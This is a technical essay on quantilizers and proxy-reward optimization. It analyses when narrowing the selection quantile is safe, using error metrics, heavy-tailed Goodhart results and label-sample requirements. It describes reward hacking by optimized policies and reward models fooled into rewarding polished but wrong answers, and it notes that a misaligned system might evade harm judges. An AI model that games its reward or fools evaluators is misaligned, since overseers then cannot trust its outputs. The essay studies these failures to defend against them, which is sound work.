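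Narrowing the quantile may even give good results for a while. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, model an agent that knows its environment and pursues a proxy built from limited information about what its designers want. They prove that, under their conditions, a fully capable maximizer does worse than an agent that knows nothing, unless the proxy contains a prohibitive amount of information. But however little information the designers can supply, some proxy optimized to a limited degree does better than the ignorant agent, a result they call "Goldilocks' Law". True value rises with optimization at first and collapses later, so designers get encouraging results from each step while it is still rising.

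The information requirement is so large because the agent can't reach most outcomes. A proxy that identified only one safe outcome would be little use if the agent couldn't reach it, so the proxy has to identify many, perhaps millions or billions by Marklund and colleagues' estimate. An ordinary improvement in a proxy falls far short of that. The main theorem makes the harsh assumption that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. An extension relaxes this by grouping similar outcomes, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would still be very large. Their work is good support for capping optimization, but it doesn't show that the cap should stay fixed. The right degree of optimization could well rise as the proxy gains information, and they don't calculate how fast.

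Gillen's answer that a q derived from theory is less tempting to change has some merit. A team with a formula can't narrow q just because the last reduction went well; it has to produce a lower k.

But the team also estimates k, and Gillen's post illustrates how much the choice of method could matter. In its example, a theoretical bound on the error of a handwritten-digit classifier was about 16%, while the estimated true error was 1.8%. If a team made the same switch for k, from a cautious bound to a direct estimate, k would drop almost ninefold without any change in the proxy. With exponential scores the best q equals k, so following the formula would mean cutting q almost ninefold too. The team might make this switch honestly, since the direct estimate may be closer to the truth, but the harm ceiling would still rise almost ninefold.

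Gillen's answer also applies to a fixed quantile. A q equal to h/H comes from theory as much as one calculated from k does, and an outsider can check whether it has changed without having to judge an error estimate. Designers can't defend a number that somebody chose years ago for reasons nobody wrote down. They will want to change it, and they won't be able to tell how far they can safely move it.

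### Error among the highest scores

The strongest argument for keeping the quantile fixed is tail error, the proxy's error on the rare actions with the most extreme scores. Designers estimate k mostly from ordinary actions, and narrowing q shifts the system toward extreme ones. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) models designers who accept a proxy if it differs from the true value by more than a set tolerance in fewer than a set share of sampled cases. It proves that however strict both limits are, some proxy passes and still gives its highest score to the worst possible state, because it can match the true value almost everywhere and spike at that state. A maximizer would choose that state. If the spike covers 1% of the base distribution, a quantilizer lands on it at most 10% of the time at q = 0.1, but could land on it every time at q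 = 0.01. The theorem shows that such proxies exist, not that they are likely, and Cross and colleagues expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well behaved. But harder selection favors overestimates even without a spike. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026), a study of simulated robots, reports that as a system chose among more candidate actions, it increasingly picked ones with over-optimistic scores. A lower k therefore justifies a narrower q only if the error has also fallen among the actions that the narrower quantile would keep.

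## What an accuracy figure says about the highest-scoring actions

An accuracy figure averages a proxy's errors over ordinary actions, so the average can be small even if the error on a few of them is large. How large depends on the kind of average. If two teams each find that their proxy's error has halved, one may be justified in halving the quantile q and the other in cutting it to a quarter, because they averaged the error differently.

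### Mean, root-mean-square and largest error

A quantilizer's loss here means the average amount by which the true utility of its chosen action falls short of the action's proxy score. Taylor's k is an upper bound on the proxy's mean overestimate across the base distribution, so by the cost bound, the loss is at most k/q.

Designers may instead know the root-mean-square error, s. To get it, they square the error on each action, average the squares over the base distribution and take the square root. Squares are never negative, so the cost bound applies to them too, and the mean squared error in the top slice is at most s²/q. The mean of a set of numbers can't exceed their root mean square, so

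E_Q[U − V] ≤ √(E_Q[(U − V)²]) ≤ s/√q.

If designers know that no overestimate is larger than M, the loss can't exceed M at any q, because an average can't exceed its largest term.

| What the designers measured | Limit on the loss | Narrowest q at the same limit once the error halves, starting from 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error, k | k/q | 0.05 |
| Root-mean-square error, s | s/√q | 0.025 |
| Largest error, M | M | no minimum |

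Squaring gives large errors more weight, so a fall in s is better evidence about the worst actions than the same fall in k. If the error were measured with fourth powers instead of squares, halving it would let q fall to a sixteenth of its previous value.

That doesn't mean s always gives a tighter limit on the loss than k. Suppose a proxy overestimates the top 0.1% of actions by 10 and gets everything else right. Its k is 0.01, its s is about 0.32 and its M is 10. At q = 0.1, the limits from k, s and M are 0.1, 1 and 10 respectively, and the true loss is 0.1. At q = 0.001, all three limits equal 10. The limit from s starts out looser than the limit from k but rises more slowly as q shrinks.

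Huang and colleagues prove that for any way of choosing among a language model's answers, there is a case where it falls short of a good comparison policy by at least a quarter of s√C, so a better selection method can't remove the square root. C is the comparison policy's coverage, which measures how heavily it concentrates on answers that are rare under the original model. A q-quantilizer has a coverage of 1/q. A system that uses a reward model with s = 0.1 to try to match a policy as selective as a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may therefore fall short by 0.25 or more.

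A quantilizer is of little use to designers who know M, the most by which their proxy can overrate an action. Carey proves that if the proxy can also underrate actions by any amount, the best guarantee comes from either maximizing or imitating. Any departure from imitation risks losing the full M, so a system that departs from it may as well choose the highest-scoring action. With uniform scores between 0 and 1 and M = 0.1, a maximizer is guaranteed 0.9, while a quantilizer with q = 0.2 is guaranteed only 0.8.

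A limit on how far the proxy can differ from the true reward is hard to find. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) rejects the assumption that one exists because, in many realistic cases where a system exploits a flawed score, the two differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

### Errors that cancel

The easiest check on a proxy is to compare the average score of a batch of human actions with their average outcome. This measures only the net error. Carey's result shows that if individual errors can be of any size, a limit on the net error gives a guarantee only for pure imitation.

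Two actions are enough for the proof, one that the system picks more often than people do and one that it picks less often. Suppose people pick each 1% of the time. The proxy overrates the first by 100, which puts it in the top slice, and underrates the second by 100, which keeps it out, so the net error is zero. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks the overrated action 10% of the time and never picks the underrated one, so it loses 10 on average. If both errors were a million, the net error would still be zero, but the loss would be 100,000.

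If the proxy underestimates by at most b, Carey's extra term raises the limit on the loss to (k + b)/q − b. With b = 1, k = 0.02 and q = 0.1, that is 9.2, compared with 0.2 if the proxy never underestimates. The extra term also allows almost no narrowing. Halving k to 0.01 would let q fall only from 0.1 to 0.099 without raising the limit, because b makes up most of k + b and the improvement doesn't reduce b.

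Root-mean-square error (s) doesn't have this problem, because squared errors can't cancel. In the two-action example, s is about 14, which limits the loss at q = 0.1 to about 45. The true loss is only 10, but s grows with the errors, so the limit holds however large they get. A team that can obtain only one figure should prefer s to a net average.

### An improvement that misses the top of the ranking

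In a hypothetical case, most actions have mediocre proxy scores with small errors. A smaller group of better actions has higher scores that are still about right. The proxy badly overestimates the few actions with the highest scores.

A quantile that is too wide contains mostly mediocre actions, and one that is too narrow contains only the actions with the very highest proxy scores. A quantile between these takes in much of a small group of high-scoring actions in which the good outnumber the bad. If every high score comes with a large error, this group doesn't exist and no quantile will work. The proxy's average error mostly reflects its error on the mediocre actions, so designers can't tell from it at what score the bad actions begin.

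The following calculation puts numbers on the chart. The proxy overestimates 99.9% of actions by 0.05 and the 0.1% that score highest by 10. The mean error is

k = 0.999 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 10 ≈ 0.06.

At q = 0.1, the badly overrated actions make up 0.001/0.1 = 1% of the slice. The loss is 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0.05 ≈ 0.15.

Now the designers improve the proxy on ordinary actions, where they have plenty of data. The error there falls to 0.01, while the error on the top 0.1% stays at 10. The mean error drops to about 0.02, a third of what it was, so the designers also cut q to a third, or 0.033. The badly overrated actions now make up 3% of the slice, and the loss is 0.03 × 10 + 0.97 × 0.01 ≈ 0.31.

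| | q | Share of the slice that the proxy overrates by 10 | Loss | Limit k/q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 0.1 | 1% | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| After, with q cut in proportion | 0.033 | 3% | 0.31 | 0.6 |
| After, with q held | 0.1 | 1% | 0.11 | 0.2 |

The theorem is correct in every row. The designers kept the limit at 0.6, as they intended, and the loss doubled underneath it.

The improvement gave no reason to change q. It lowered the score of every ordinary action by 0.04, which left the order of the actions unchanged. At any given q the quantilizer draws the same actions as before, so the q with the highest true utility is also the same. The loss in the last row fell only because the scores moved closer to the true utilities.

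Narrowing might still be worthwhile for other reasons. If scores are exponential with a mean of 1, cutting q from 0.1 to 0.033 raises the mean score by 1.1, far more than the extra loss of 0.2. But the designers could have made the same gain before they changed the proxy. If scores are uniform between 0 and 1, the cut raises the mean score by only 0.03 and the loss by 0.2, so narrowing is a mistake both before and after the change.

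These designers would have done better to use root-mean-square error, which falls only from 0.320 to 0.316 because the errors of 10 account for nearly all of it. Keeping s/√q constant would then let them lower q from 0.1 to 0.098.

### Correlation with the true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues judge a proxy by its correlation r with the true reward, across the situations and actions that a base policy produces. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the base policy here plays the part of the base distribution. Reward hacking, in their definition, occurs when a policy that optimizes the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Their main theorem puts a floor under the improvement:

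true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

Each gain is the improvement over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of the reward in question. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy. It is the average ratio of an action's new probability to its base probability, taken over the new policy's choices, minus 1.

The proof resembles the derivation of s/√q. If both rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with the true reward has a root-mean-square size of √(1 − r²). Departing from the base policy can magnify that part by a factor of at most √χ².

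For a quantilizer, every action in the slice has a ratio of 1/q, so χ² is 1/q − 1 and the penalty is √((1 − r²)(1/q − 1)). If r rises from 0.8 to 0.954, √(1 − r²) halves from 0.6 to 0.3. At r = 0.8 and q = 0.1, the penalty is 1.8 standard deviations. At r = 0.954, q can fall to 0.027 before the penalty reaches 1.8 again. This is close to 0.025, the quarter of the original q that the root-mean-square error bound allows.

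To get the highest guaranteed gain, designers should balance the penalty against the rise in score. The next calculation gives the best q when scores follow a bell curve.

| Correlation r | √(1 − r²) | Best q | Guaranteed gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.033 | 1.48 |

The table supports narrowing the quantile as the proxy improves, but the quantiles in it are wide. With a correlation of 0.8, a quantilizer at q = 0.1 is not guaranteed to improve on imitation, because the top tenth of a bell curve averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, which is less than the penalty of 1.8. Even a correlation of 0.99 justifies narrowing only to about the top one in thirty actions.

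Correlation is also a better guide than the mean error in the example where the proxy improved only on ordinary actions. The gap between the errors on the two groups grew from 9.95 to 9.99, so r would fall very slightly, and designers following this rule would have no reason to narrow the quantile.

Mean squared error also gives a lower bound on the correlation r. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the error is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, r is at least 1 − ε. An error of 5% of the variance therefore guarantees a correlation of at least 0.95.

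The floor on the true gain is sometimes useless. For any r below 1, the paper constructs a case in which some policy beats the base policy on both rewards but the theorem guarantees no improvement. The divergence must cover both the actions a policy takes and the states it reaches. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy drove glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can rule out such failures. The formula 1/q − 1 therefore applies to a single decision, or to a quantilizer that ranks whole plans.

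### How the correlation rule performed

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in five simulated settings, none of which used a quantilizer. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was short commutes. A policy that optimized only the proxy parked a car on the on-ramp, which let highway traffic flow freely but left everyone behind the car waiting indefinitely. In the chatbot setting, a small reward model served as the proxy and a much larger one as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

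| Setting | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with the best χ² penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

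In all five settings, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, yet optimizing it without a penalty did worse than keeping the base policy. With the penalty, optimizing the same proxies improved on the base policy, and in traffic and insulin dosing it achieved most of the possible improvement.

These are best cases, however, because the researchers tried many penalty strengths and reported the one with the highest true reward. Designers who can't observe the true reward couldn't choose that way. The choice mattered a great deal in the traffic simulation, where the best penalty strength was 0.00004. Halving it left the median at −1.35 thousand but made the results vary widely across runs, with a standard deviation of 30 thousand. Halving it again lowered the median to −54 thousand, almost as bad as having no penalty.

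According to the theorem's formula, the strength that worked is right for a correlation of about 0.98, and the one that failed is right for about 0.999. Neither correlation was measured, and the best strength in practice may differ from the formula's. Still, the two values are close enough that slightly overestimating the correlation could remove the protection.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, replaced the penalty with a direct search for the worst case. Their system trains against whichever reward function does it the most damage while keeping a correlation of r with the proxy. They solve for that function exactly, and the guaranteed gain becomes

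r × (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

For bell-curve scores with r = 0.9 and q = 0.19, this raises the guarantee from 0.59 to 0.64 standard deviations. The earlier theorem's guarantee was therefore somewhat lower than necessary, but not by enough to change the overall conclusion.

The next table compares the policies from the two methods, with rewards in standard deviations relative to the base policy.

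| Setting | True reward, penalty | True reward, worst-case training | Worst case, penalty | Worst case, worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.91 | 12.70 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic policy | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin dosing | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Chatbot | 8.30 | 5.38 | −1.84 | −0.10 |
| Watering tomatoes | 6.28 | 4.56 | −1.51 | −1.37 |

As expected, worst-case training improved the worst case in every environment, but it lowered the true reward in traffic, the chatbot and the tomato world. The enormous worst-case figures for traffic and pandemic policy show that a policy can do well on the reward the researchers had in mind and still do disastrously under another reward with the same correlation.

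Part of the trouble came from estimating χ². Both methods train a neural network to estimate how far a policy differs from the base policy. Liu and colleagues found that the original method trained this network too little, so some of its policies still visited states that the base policy never reached. More training helped, and in the tomato world it gave the penalty method the best worst-case result of all, −1.09. A quantilizer that draws its candidates directly from the base distribution doesn't need such a network, because its divergence can be calculated from q.

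Neither method offers a principled way to choose r. Liu and colleagues suggest labeling a sample of ordinary behavior with the true reward and using the lower end of a confidence interval for the correlation. For a sample of 400 with a measured correlation of 0.90, the standard formula gives a lower end of 0.88. This caution would lower the estimate by only 0.02, but the formula assumes roughly bell-shaped data, and a few rare, enormous errors would break that assumption.

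Their own results show that trusting the proxy too much can do harm. In the traffic experiments, the base policy had a true reward of −1,004. Training with r = 0.3 raised it to −750, while training with r = 0.9 lowered it to −1,337. But r = 0.1 gave −1,428, even though excessive caution should have kept the reward close to the base policy's. Some of the damage probably came from the training process, so these runs don't isolate the effect of r.

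### Accuracy on pairs of answers

For language models, the usual accuracy figure is the share of answer pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. This figure depends only on the order of the answers. Sriraman and Block point out that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still have an arbitrarily large squared error. They also prove that a low error rate on pairs doesn't guarantee a small loss in expected true reward.

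Even when performance is measured by win rate, a reward model with high accuracy can rank bad answers at the top. Suppose a reward model ranks all answers perfectly except that it puts the worst 1% at the very top. It is wrong only about pairs that contain exactly one of those answers, which make up about 2% of all pairs, so its accuracy is about 98%. A quantilizer using this reward model beats a fresh answer from the original model about 86% of the time at both q = 0.2 and q = 0.1. At q = 0.02 it wins half the time, which is no better than imitating the original model. At q = 0.01 it always returns one of the worst answers and almost never wins.

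The earlier formula for win rates gives q = 0.2 at this accuracy, so designers who used it would have avoided the dangerous range. It gives this value because it assumes that all the errors fall in the slice.

The formula also needs the accuracy on answers that the system itself would produce, but published benchmarks, such as *RewardBench*, measure accuracy on other answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmark accuracy may mislead when the benchmark's prompts or answers differ substantially from those used in training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 was much worse than accuracy on the training prompts at predicting which reward model would train a better language model, and that the correlation for RewardBench 2 was negative.

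However, the benchmark's own paper, *RewardBench 2* (2025), found that benchmark scores strongly predicted performance in best-of-N sampling across 113 reward models. In training, results also depended on whether the reward model and the language model came from the same family.

These findings are compatible. Best-of-N picks among answers that the original model already gives, while training changes the model and can lead it to give answers unlike any in the benchmark. A quantilizer also stays within its base distribution, so the best-of-N result probably applies to it better. But that result only helps designers choose a reward model. To decide how small q can be, they need to know how often that reward model is wrong about the answers in the top q fraction.

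## Whether error among the highest-scoring actions can be measured

How much designers can learn about the top of the ranking from data on ordinary actions depends on how quickly large errors become rare.

### Heavy and light tails

A quantity has a light tail if, as x grows, its chance of exceeding x falls at least as fast as some exponential, and a heavy tail if that chance falls more slowly than every exponential. Normal distributions have light tails, while Pareto, lognormal and Student's t distributions have heavy ones. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, usually only one of them is large.

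A proxy score equals the true utility plus an error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied a system that picks at random among the actions whose score exceeds a threshold. A quantilizer does the same, and raising the threshold narrows its quantile q. One of their theorems assumes that the error is independent of true utility and has a heavy tail, sufficiently heavier than that of true utility. As the threshold rises, the average true utility of the selected actions then falls back to the average of the base distribution. Another theorem assumes that the error is independent but has a tail that thins faster than any exponential. If true utility has no upper limit, its average among the selected actions then grows without limit as the threshold rises.

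Suppose half of all actions are good, with a true utility of 1, and the rest are worthless, with a true utility of 0. An action that scores 10 is either good with an error of 9 or worthless with an error of 10. If errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so the action is almost certainly good. If errors follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, an error of 9 is only 1.5 times as likely as an error of 10.

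| Score | Chance the action is good, bell-curve error | Chance, Student's t error | Chance, Student's t error halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.9% | 68% | 70% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 60% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 51% | 51% |

Halving every error hardly changes the last column, because a heavy-tailed error is still heavy-tailed after it shrinks. But it makes a score of 10 about eight times rarer, so misleading scores start further up the ranking. A more accurate proxy therefore delays the decline in true utility but doesn't prevent it.

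Improving the proxy can postpone the peak only a little. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) simulated best-of-N sampling with heavy-tailed errors. Raising the proxy's correlation with true utility from 0.5 to 0.95, which requires shrinking the errors more than fivefold, increased the best number of drafts only from 12 to 32. A team that kept k/q constant would have gone from 12 to about 63 drafts and overshot the peak. With equal numbers of good and worthless actions, as in the table, the best number was 11 at error scales of both 3 and 1, so that improvement gave no reason to select harder.

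In Kwa and colleagues' simulation, the proxy's correlation with true utility was about 0.89 in most cases, and N ran from 1 to 65,536. With normally distributed errors, true utility rose across the whole range. With lognormal or Student's t errors, it peaked at an N of around 100 or 1,000 in five of six cases and then declined. In the sixth, it peaked at a much larger N.

True utility often has an upper limit, as when an answer is simply right or wrong. Gui and colleagues prove that heavy-tailed errors still bring true utility back to its average when it has such a limit. With bell-curve errors it can approach the limit, and with exponential-tailed errors it levels off in between. A few heavy-tailed errors are enough to cause the decline. If the error follows a bell curve for 99.99% of actions and a Student's t distribution for the rest, nearly all actions with high enough scores come from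 the rare group.

Even if the proxy's error has a light tail, the highest-scoring actions may not be good if the error depends on true utility. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the proxy is exactly right about very good and very bad actions but has normally distributed errors with mean zero on mediocre ones. Almost all the highest-scoring actions are then mediocre. Gui and colleagues found that if errors are largest on the worst actions, selecting hard on the proxy can do worse than picking at random. In one simulated case, true utility began to fall as selection became stronger, although the proxy still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

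When scores are heavy-tailed, a quantilizer does have one advantage, which is that it limits how much more likely any answer can become. Developers who train language models on a reward score usually penalize the KL divergence from the original model instead, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed scores, a policy can reach any average score with almost no divergence. For example, if scores follow a Pareto distribution with exponent 2 and a minimum of 1, one answer in a trillion scores above a million. A policy that raises this to one in 10,000 adds about 200 to the average score, while the divergence stays below 0.002. It makes those answers 100 million times as likely, whereas a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can make no answer more than 100 times as likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds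 for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that stricter divergence limits and best-of-N sampling also bound the growth in score for a broad class of heavy tails.

Kwa and colleagues produced the failure in a real training run by adding a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the" to a small language model's reward. The training software adjusted the penalty to hold the divergence near a target, but the model ended up repeating "the" and scored above a billion.

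### Tests on two reward models

Whether real proxies have heavy-tailed errors is an empirical question. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model.

Kwa and colleagues compared the scores with a bell curve and an exponential distribution, and also used the Hill estimator. This takes the largest values in a sample and averages the logarithms of their ratios to the smallest value in that group. If the tail follows a power law, the estimate settles at a stable value as the group changes size. The estimate never settled for the scores on Llama's text, and their distribution looked roughly like a bell curve. The distribution of the Pythia model's scores also looked roughly like a bell curve. Starling's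 scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, though Kwa and colleagues judged them consistent with a light one.

Random samples rarely reach the extremes, so the experiments also included a search for the token sequences that Starling scores highest. The best one found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's text. Llama's probability of generating it was about 1 in 10^582. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02, at a KL divergence of more than 13. The search therefore found nothing resembling the catastrophic case.

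Kwa and colleagues measured the reward but not true utility. They infer that the error is light-tailed because a heavy-tailed error would normally make the reward heavy-tailed too. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the error is independent of true utility, and they doubt that it is. They point to earlier experiments in which true utility fell as systems optimized reward models harder, which light-tailed, independent errors wouldn't explain. The samples were also small for this purpose, since only 16 of 16,000 sequences belong to the top 0.1%.

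Later evidence supports the doubt about independence. Gui and colleagues used public data in which 13 reward models, including Starling 7B-alpha, scored 32 answers to each of about 500 prompts on each of five tasks. Automatic checks had established which answers were correct. On programming problems, picking the answer Starling scored highest out of 32 lowered the share of correct answers by 16.5 percentage points compared with picking at random, a drop that its light-tailed scores did not indicate.

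Across all 65 combinations of reward model and task, the spread of the top scores was no better than chance at predicting where a limit on N would help. This counts against methods that use the scores alone to decide how cautiously to select. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) applies the Hill estimator to the scores for each prompt and selects more cautiously when many of them are close to the maximum, which is what a heavy tail means for scores with an upper limit. The method outperformed fixed rules in that paper's tests, but Gui and colleagues could not compare it directly with their own method because their data lacked the scaling it needs.

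The correctness labels were a much better guide. Gui and colleagues compared the share of correct answers in the top eighth of the ranking with the share among all answers. The top eighth had a lower share in six of the 65 combinations, all in programming, and this comparison predicted almost perfectly where a limit on N would help. Ordinary accuracy on pairs of answers predicted it almost perfectly too, because in this data the reward models that performed poorly in the top eighth also performed poorly on average.

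### How many labels a guarantee needs

These researchers could check answers automatically. Designers who can't must have people label a sample, which can easily miss rare failures. If one action in 1,000 is a failure, a sample of 1,000 actions has a 37% chance of containing no failures.

Suppose the proxy can overestimate an action's utility by up to 10, and the designers label 10,000 actions from the base distribution and find no errors. The next calculation gives the largest average error, k, that they must still allow for at 95% confidence, and the resulting limit on a quantilizer's loss, k/q.

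| Method | Largest average error still possible | k/q at q = 0.1 | k/q at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | 0.12 | 1.2 | 12 |
| Variance-based bound | 0.009 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Counting nonzero errors | 0.003 | 0.03 | 0.3 |

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the number of labels and the range of possible errors. At q = 0.01, its limit of 12 is useless because no error can exceed 10. The variance-based bound (empirical Bernstein) also uses the spread of the observed errors and is about 14 times lower. The last method uses the fact that if more than about three actions in 10,000 had any error, the sample would probably have included one.

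The variance-based bound's advantage over Hoeffding's inequality shrinks once errors appear. If ten of the 10,000 labels showed an error of 10, the observed average would be 0.01. The true average could then be as high as 0.13 under Hoeffding's inequality and 0.027 under the variance-based bound, about a fivefold difference.

All three methods need a known maximum error. Without one, the labels can bound the frequency of errors but not their size, and a single unseen error could dominate the average, as can happen when errors are heavy-tailed.

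Designers can avoid dividing by q if they label the top slice directly. They draw actions from the base distribution, score them all, and label only those in the slice. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 actions in the slice is a failure, they need about 30,000 labels with no failures. That takes 300,000 draws at q = 0.1 and 3 million at q = 0.01. If one failure turns up, the number of labels needed rises to about 47,000.

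Scoring 3 million actions may take little compute, but labeling the top 1%, or 30,000 actions, at a minute each takes 500 hours. Labeling all 3 million would take 50,000 hours. In the earlier harm-budget example, the human record alone guaranteed a disaster rate of at most one in 10,000 at q = 0.1. Labels from the top 1% could establish the same limit at q = 0.01, where the human record alone guarantees only a rate of at most one in 1,000.

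Labels from a wider quantile help only a little in measuring the failure rate in a narrower one. Of 30,000 failure-free labels from the top 10%, about 3,000 fall in the top 1%. Those 3,000 show only that the failure rate in the top 1% is below one in 1,000. The cost bound already implies the same limit when q shrinks tenfold. Designers who narrow the quantile in stages can reuse the 3,000 labels, but they need 27,000 more from the top 1% to restore the original limit of one in 10,000.

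### Failures that people can't recognize

The calculations above assume that every label is correct. If reviewers miss half of all failures, 30,000 clean labels show only that the failure rate is below one in 5,000. If they miss nine out of ten, the upper bound rises to one in 1,000. If reviewers also raise a false alarm once in 1,000 actions, the sample would contain about 30 false alarms, and the designers would have to investigate each one before they could call the sample clean.

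Extreme actions are probably harder to judge than ordinary ones because, as the *AISC team report* pointed out, designers usually have little data where the optimal actions lie. In the programming data, Gui and colleagues found that the incorrect answers that reward models ranked highly were about 13% longer than average and more likely to run without syntax errors and to include documentation. Automatic tests exposed the errors, but a hurried reviewer might have missed them because the answers looked polished.

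The reviewers' mistakes may also match the proxy's. Many proxies learn from human ratings, so an action can score highly because it fools people. If similar people then label the highest-scoring actions, their labels will agree with the proxy's scores, and collecting more labels won't reveal the error. Nobody can be sure of the outcome of some actions, such as a trading plan that might crash a market, without carrying them out.

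### What happens to the evidence when the proxy changes

Each proxy defines its own top slice. When designers replace the proxy, some actions leave the slice and others enter it, and a clean record for the old slice is no evidence about the actions that enter. Suppose a new proxy replaces a fifth of the slice. If one in 100 of the new actions fails, the new slice has a failure rate of at least one in 500, even if the designers had shown that the old rate was below one in 10,000.

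A small change to a reward model's input can greatly change the error rate among its highest-scoring answers. Gui and colleagues had a reward model called Tulu score the same 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems twice, first with the question included and then with the answer alone. Removing the question lowered the share of correct answers in the top 1% from above average to below average, and the best N fell from 64 to 4. The changed message format was probably part of the cause, because the drop largely disappeared when the researchers kept the format and blanked out the question.

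Error among the highest-scoring actions also depends on the base distribution. On programming problems, a reward model called Eurus gave its highest scores to unusually good answers when Llama 3 had written them and to unusually bad ones when Claude 3 Haiku had. Designers who switch to a new model of human behavior therefore also need new evidence about this error.

Designers may be able to reuse some of their old labels, because a label records what an action is worth, which doesn't depend on the proxy. They can score the labeled actions with the new proxy to see which ones fall in the new slice. If the new slice keeps four fifths of the old one, about 24,000 of 30,000 labels still apply, and the designers need only about 6,000 more for the actions new to the slice. If the new proxy ranks all actions in the same order as before, as in the two-group example, all the labels still apply, but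 the change gives no reason to narrow q.

However, designers are likely to train the new proxy on those labels, because labels from the top slice are the most useful for correcting its errors. Once the proxy has been trained on them, its performance on them no longer shows how it does on other actions. Designers can hold some labels back for testing, as Gui and colleagues did when they chose a limit on N with half the data and checked it on the other half, but the labels they hold back can't be used to improve the proxy.

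### Cheaper ways to estimate rare failures

The sample sizes above are for plain random sampling, but a technique called importance sampling can require far fewer samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a language model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. They sample from the altered model and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. An answer that is 50 times as likely under the altered model therefore counts for one fiftieth. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the original model's rate of harmful answers.

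Angell and colleagues' method matched estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. To apply it to a quantilizer, designers would count only failures that scored within the top slice, then divide the estimated rate by q, the fraction of the base distribution in that slice. A failure rate of one in 10,000 within the top 1% means one such failure per million draws from the base distribution. The researchers checked their method against 10,000 ordinary samples per question, so they could not confirm its accuracy for events that rare.

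The method requires access to the model's weights and a second model to judge harm. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes and that a capable misaligned system might evade them. The altered model may also rarely produce kinds of failure that the designers didn't think to steer it toward. Each estimate is specific to a question, and rewording one question, without trying to trick the model, raised a Llama model's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in 8 million to 28%.

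Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of a rare event without access to the model's weights by breaking the event into a series of more common ones. To estimate a one-in-10,000 event, they could find the worst tenth of cases, search near those for the worst tenth again, and continue for four stages in all. They needed as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often prompts led a model to write at extreme length. Length comes in degrees, so each stage can build on the one before, but a disaster that gives no partial warning would provide nothing to guide the search. The prompts also came from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues caution that their results aren't estimates of how often models misbehave in use. This is less of a problem for a quantilizer whose designers can sample from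 its actual base distribution.

Adversarial search, such as searching for sequences that Starling scores highly, finds failures but doesn't measure how common they are. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) stresses this difference. It matters for a quantilizer because, by the cost bound, the sequence that Llama would write once in 10^582 tries is harmless at any practical q. A vast number of such sequences could still add up to a real risk, and a search that finds no failures may have missed some.

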